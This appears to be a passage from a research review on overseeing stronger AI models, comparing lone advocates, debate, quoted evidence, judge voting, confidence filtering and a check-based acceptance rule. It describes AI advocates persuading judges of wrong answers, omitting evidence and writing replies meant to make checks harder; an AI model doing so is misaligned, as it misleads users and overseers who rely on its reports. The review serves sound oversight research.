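Without marked quotations, an advocate for the wrong answer can invent a different story, and a judge who has never seen the real story cannot tell. Quotations prevent that, but any commentary around them still helps advocates for the wrong answer more than advocates for the right one. In the invented session about Hobbs, the line about his dead body was genuine, but the connection to the army came from the advocate's argument. Khan and colleagues kept both quotations and arguments in their main tests because people find that format more natural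 to read. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey partway through the project, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

Marked quotations don't stop an advocate from leaving passages out, and such omissions contributed to 74% of the wrong verdicts people gave after hearing a lone advocate. In 14% of these verdicts, the judge accepted the wrong answer although its advocate had offered no plausible evidence. A stricter demand for quotations might have prevented those mistakes.

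Quotations can raise a judge's score above the unaided level only when there is a hidden text to quote from. Khan and colleagues suggest that other subjects will need other kinds of checked evidence, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental results for physics.

### More rounds of questions

With a GPT-4-Turbo advocate and up to six rounds, the judge's accuracy rose as the session went on. Advocates became less persuasive whether they argued for the right or the wrong answer, so those arguing for the wrong answer must have become less persuasive by a larger amount. Khan and colleagues suspect that asking more questions made the judge less eager to agree.

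Other evidence for questioning is weaker. People who questioned the advocate themselves did not differ significantly from people who read a transcript in which a model had asked the questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* mentions preliminary runs in which letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested a judge on school mathematics, and it did significantly worse than it did alone only when it could question the advocate.

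### Several judges

Khan and colleagues also had the GPT-4-Turbo judge vote several times on each transcript and took the majority. Voting added four points of accuracy in debate, and three votes gave the full gain. With a lone advocate, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point.

Suppose each vote is right with probability a, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right with probability

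3a² − 2a³

which is higher than a if a is above one half and lower if a is below it. Voting therefore makes a judge more reliable at whatever it usually does, including being fooled. If the model judge was right 95% of the time with a right advocate, as assumed earlier, three independent votes would lower its accuracy:

| | One vote | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Advocate right | 95% | 99% |
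| Advocate wrong | 13% | 5% |
| Average | 54% | 52% |

Votes by one model on one transcript are far from independent. The model reads the same misleading passage with the same weaknesses each time, so its votes mostly agree and voting rarely changes the answer. Both effects are consistent with a result near zero. Khan and colleagues read the half-point drop as more evidence that stronger judges do worse with a lone advocate, but on 400 questions it amounts to about two answers, which is too few to support that.

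Pooling people's verdicts worked much better. Khan and colleagues had four to eight human judgements per question under each procedure, and they combined them by simple majority, by taking the most confident judge's answer, and by weighting votes by confidence. Every method raised accuracy under every procedure, by up to ten points, and weighting by confidence did best. Pooling would therefore raise accuracy with a lone advocate from 78% to 88% at most, which is about as accurate as a single person judging a debate. Pooled debate verdicts were 95% to 98% accurate.

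The formula predicts a gain here because people were right more than half the time even when the advocate was wrong. If they were right 61% of the time in those cases, a majority of three would be right 66% of the time. A second reason to expect a gain is that the advocate's side varied at random between sessions, so the pool for a question usually included some people who had heard the case for the right answer and some who had heard the case for the wrong one. Arnesen and colleagues' ensembled consultancy gained accuracy from the same mixture. An assistant that gives everybody the same answer would not provide it, so part of the gain might disappear in use. Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling mainly cancels out judges' mistakes or weak performances by the advocates.

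The results from Carro and colleagues' panels are consistent with the shared-errors explanation, although the panels judged debates rather than a single advocate. Having three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 vote did not significantly improve accuracy. When seven copies discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be chance. Panels of seven drawn from five different models, and given different personas, improved from 58% to 64%.

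### Setting aside doubtful verdicts

An unsure judge can decline to answer and pass the question to someone else. Khan and colleagues tested this by discarding verdicts below a chosen confidence level and measuring accuracy on the rest. When people judged debates, a 75% cut-off kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. At every cut-off, accuracy was lower with a lone advocate than with debate.

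Filtering by confidence helped the model judge even less. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, especially with a lone advocate, and even its few most confident verdicts were not very accurate. It sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, with more than 98% confidence both times. Filtering only works if confident verdicts are more often right, but a persuasive case for a wrong answer also raises confidence, as it did among Carro and colleagues' human judges.

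High accuracy on the verdicts the filter keeps also doesn't show that the advocate helped, since those may be the easy questions. Suppose a judge working alone would get 70 of 100 questions right, including 36 of the 40 easiest. After hearing an advocate, the judge is confident only about those 40 and gets 34 of them right. The filtered accuracy is 85%, well above 70%, but the judge would have got two more of those 40 right alone. If the judge goes back to their own answers on the other 60, the total is 68 instead of 70.

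Filtering out a judge's unconfident verdicts is better than giving no help only if the remaining verdicts are more accurate than the judge's unaided answers to the same questions. Khan and colleagues could not make this comparison for human judges, because the unaided score came from a different set of questions.

### Accepting only claims that pass a check

In all of these arrangements, the judge still decides by how convincing the advocate is. Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc propose a different rule in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026). The judge may ask the advocate anything, but only passed checks count towards accepting its claim, and each check must have a known limit on how often a false claim could pass it.

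Their main example is a conference schedule that a language model claims is free of conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organizer lists all J requirements the schedule must meet, such as no overlap between sessions with the same speaker. The organizer then draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so each draw has at least a 1/J chance of picking a failed one, whatever the model says.

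Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, which is 1 − 1/J here, and let c be the lowest chance that the reviewer does the check correctly. A false claim then passes at most this often:

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The reviewer keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each passed check divides the score by q̄, and a failed check sets it to zero and ends the review with a rejection. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim. For δ = 5%, the threshold is 20. If the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most q̄, so the average score never rises above 1. Because the score also can't be negative, it can reach 20 in at most 5% of reviews of false claims, however the model adapts its answers.

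The process must also let true claims through. If the model gives a usable reply with probability at least a, and K checks are needed, a true claim passes with probability at least (ac)ᴷ. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to pass, but it also gives a true claim another chance to fail and leaves the reviewer less effort to spend on each check.

Zhang and colleagues work through a case where the reviewer checks a claimed product of two 20 × 20 matrices. Multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones exposes a wrong product at least half the time. With reliabilities they assume for illustration, five such checks accept a false product at most 3.3% of the time and accept a true one at least 91% of the time. One full multiplication of the matrices is an exact test, but a reviewer who makes an error about 6% of the time could accept a false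 product that often.

With 100 requirements and a reviewer who checks correctly 90% of the time, the rule needs 332 passed checks, more than three times the work of going through the whole list once. It needs so many because a single random draw from a long list is very weak evidence.

The guarantee applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, which excludes contested judgements and creative work. The formal version the reviewer checks must match what the user wanted to know. The limit on false passes must come from the task itself, as it does when the reviewer samples at random from a complete list, and must hold against any strategy. The figure for human reliability must hold at every point in the conversation, including after replies that are accurate but written to make the check harder, so a success rate averaged over many reviewers isn't enough. A revised answer starts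 a new review. The theorems do not require the rounds to be independent, or the model to be honest when its claim is false.

Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably. Their simulations used language models as both advocate and verifier and left out the prescribed checks and the score, so the results show only what happens when a verifier questions an advocate. Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewing answers by the stronger Sonnet 4.6 to graduate-level science questions, accepted 15% of the answers that were wrong from the start and 67% of the right ones. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. When they instructed Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on the science questions,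 Haiku accepted it in 6% of runs, and in 9% when Sonnet was also told that its verifier was a smaller model.

If the assumptions hold, the rule limits net harm. Suppose the judge writes down an answer first, adopts the advocate's answer only if it passes, and otherwise keeps the original. Adopting a correct answer can only help, and when the advocate is wrong, the judge adopts its answer at most a fraction δ of the time. The judge's accuracy can therefore fall at most dδ below the unaided score, which is 2.5 percentage points if the advocate is wrong half the time and δ is 5%.

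### Answering first

Writing down an answer before seeing the advocate's helps even without formal checks, and researchers have tested it in simpler settings. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that make users think before accepting an AI's suggestion, a technique called cognitive forcing, in an experiment with 199 people. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with plain explanations, but they rated the most effective designs worst. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

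*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews later evidence and finds that the effect of cognitive forcing is uneven. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Its authors knew of no test of cognitive forcing as a defence against manipulation in longer conversations, which are closer to what a lone advocate does.

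Zhou's small model accepted almost no wrong answers once it had committed to its own. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study and in the COVID-19 study also recorded an answer first, but many of them later abandoned right answers. Recording an answer first protects the judge only if something stops the judge from dropping it too easily.

The follow-or-ignore rule could do this, because the judge would then switch only to an advocate that is right more often than the judge is alone. The table applies the rule to four experiments:

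| Judges | Advocate right | Judge alone | With the advocate | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, science and technology | 50% | 84% | 77% | 84% |
| People, COVID-19 claims | 49% | 61% | 60% | 61% |
| People, GPT-3.5 as adviser | 75% | 55% | 71% | 75% |
| People, hidden stories | 50% | 60% | 78% | 60% |

No judge in these experiments was asked to use the rule, so the last column is a calculation, and people might not stick to the rule. It would have removed the loss in the first two rows and added four points in the third. In the fourth, it would have eliminated the 18-point gain, because it depends only on which side the advocate takes, not on the quotations. On hidden-text questions, a judge would do better to let verified evidence override the first answer, and to apply the rule only when the advocate offers nothing the judge can check.

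To use the rule, a judge also needs to know how often the advocate is right. Someone using a chatbot could learn this only from a record of the chatbot's checked answers to similar questions, with the hard ones counted separately.
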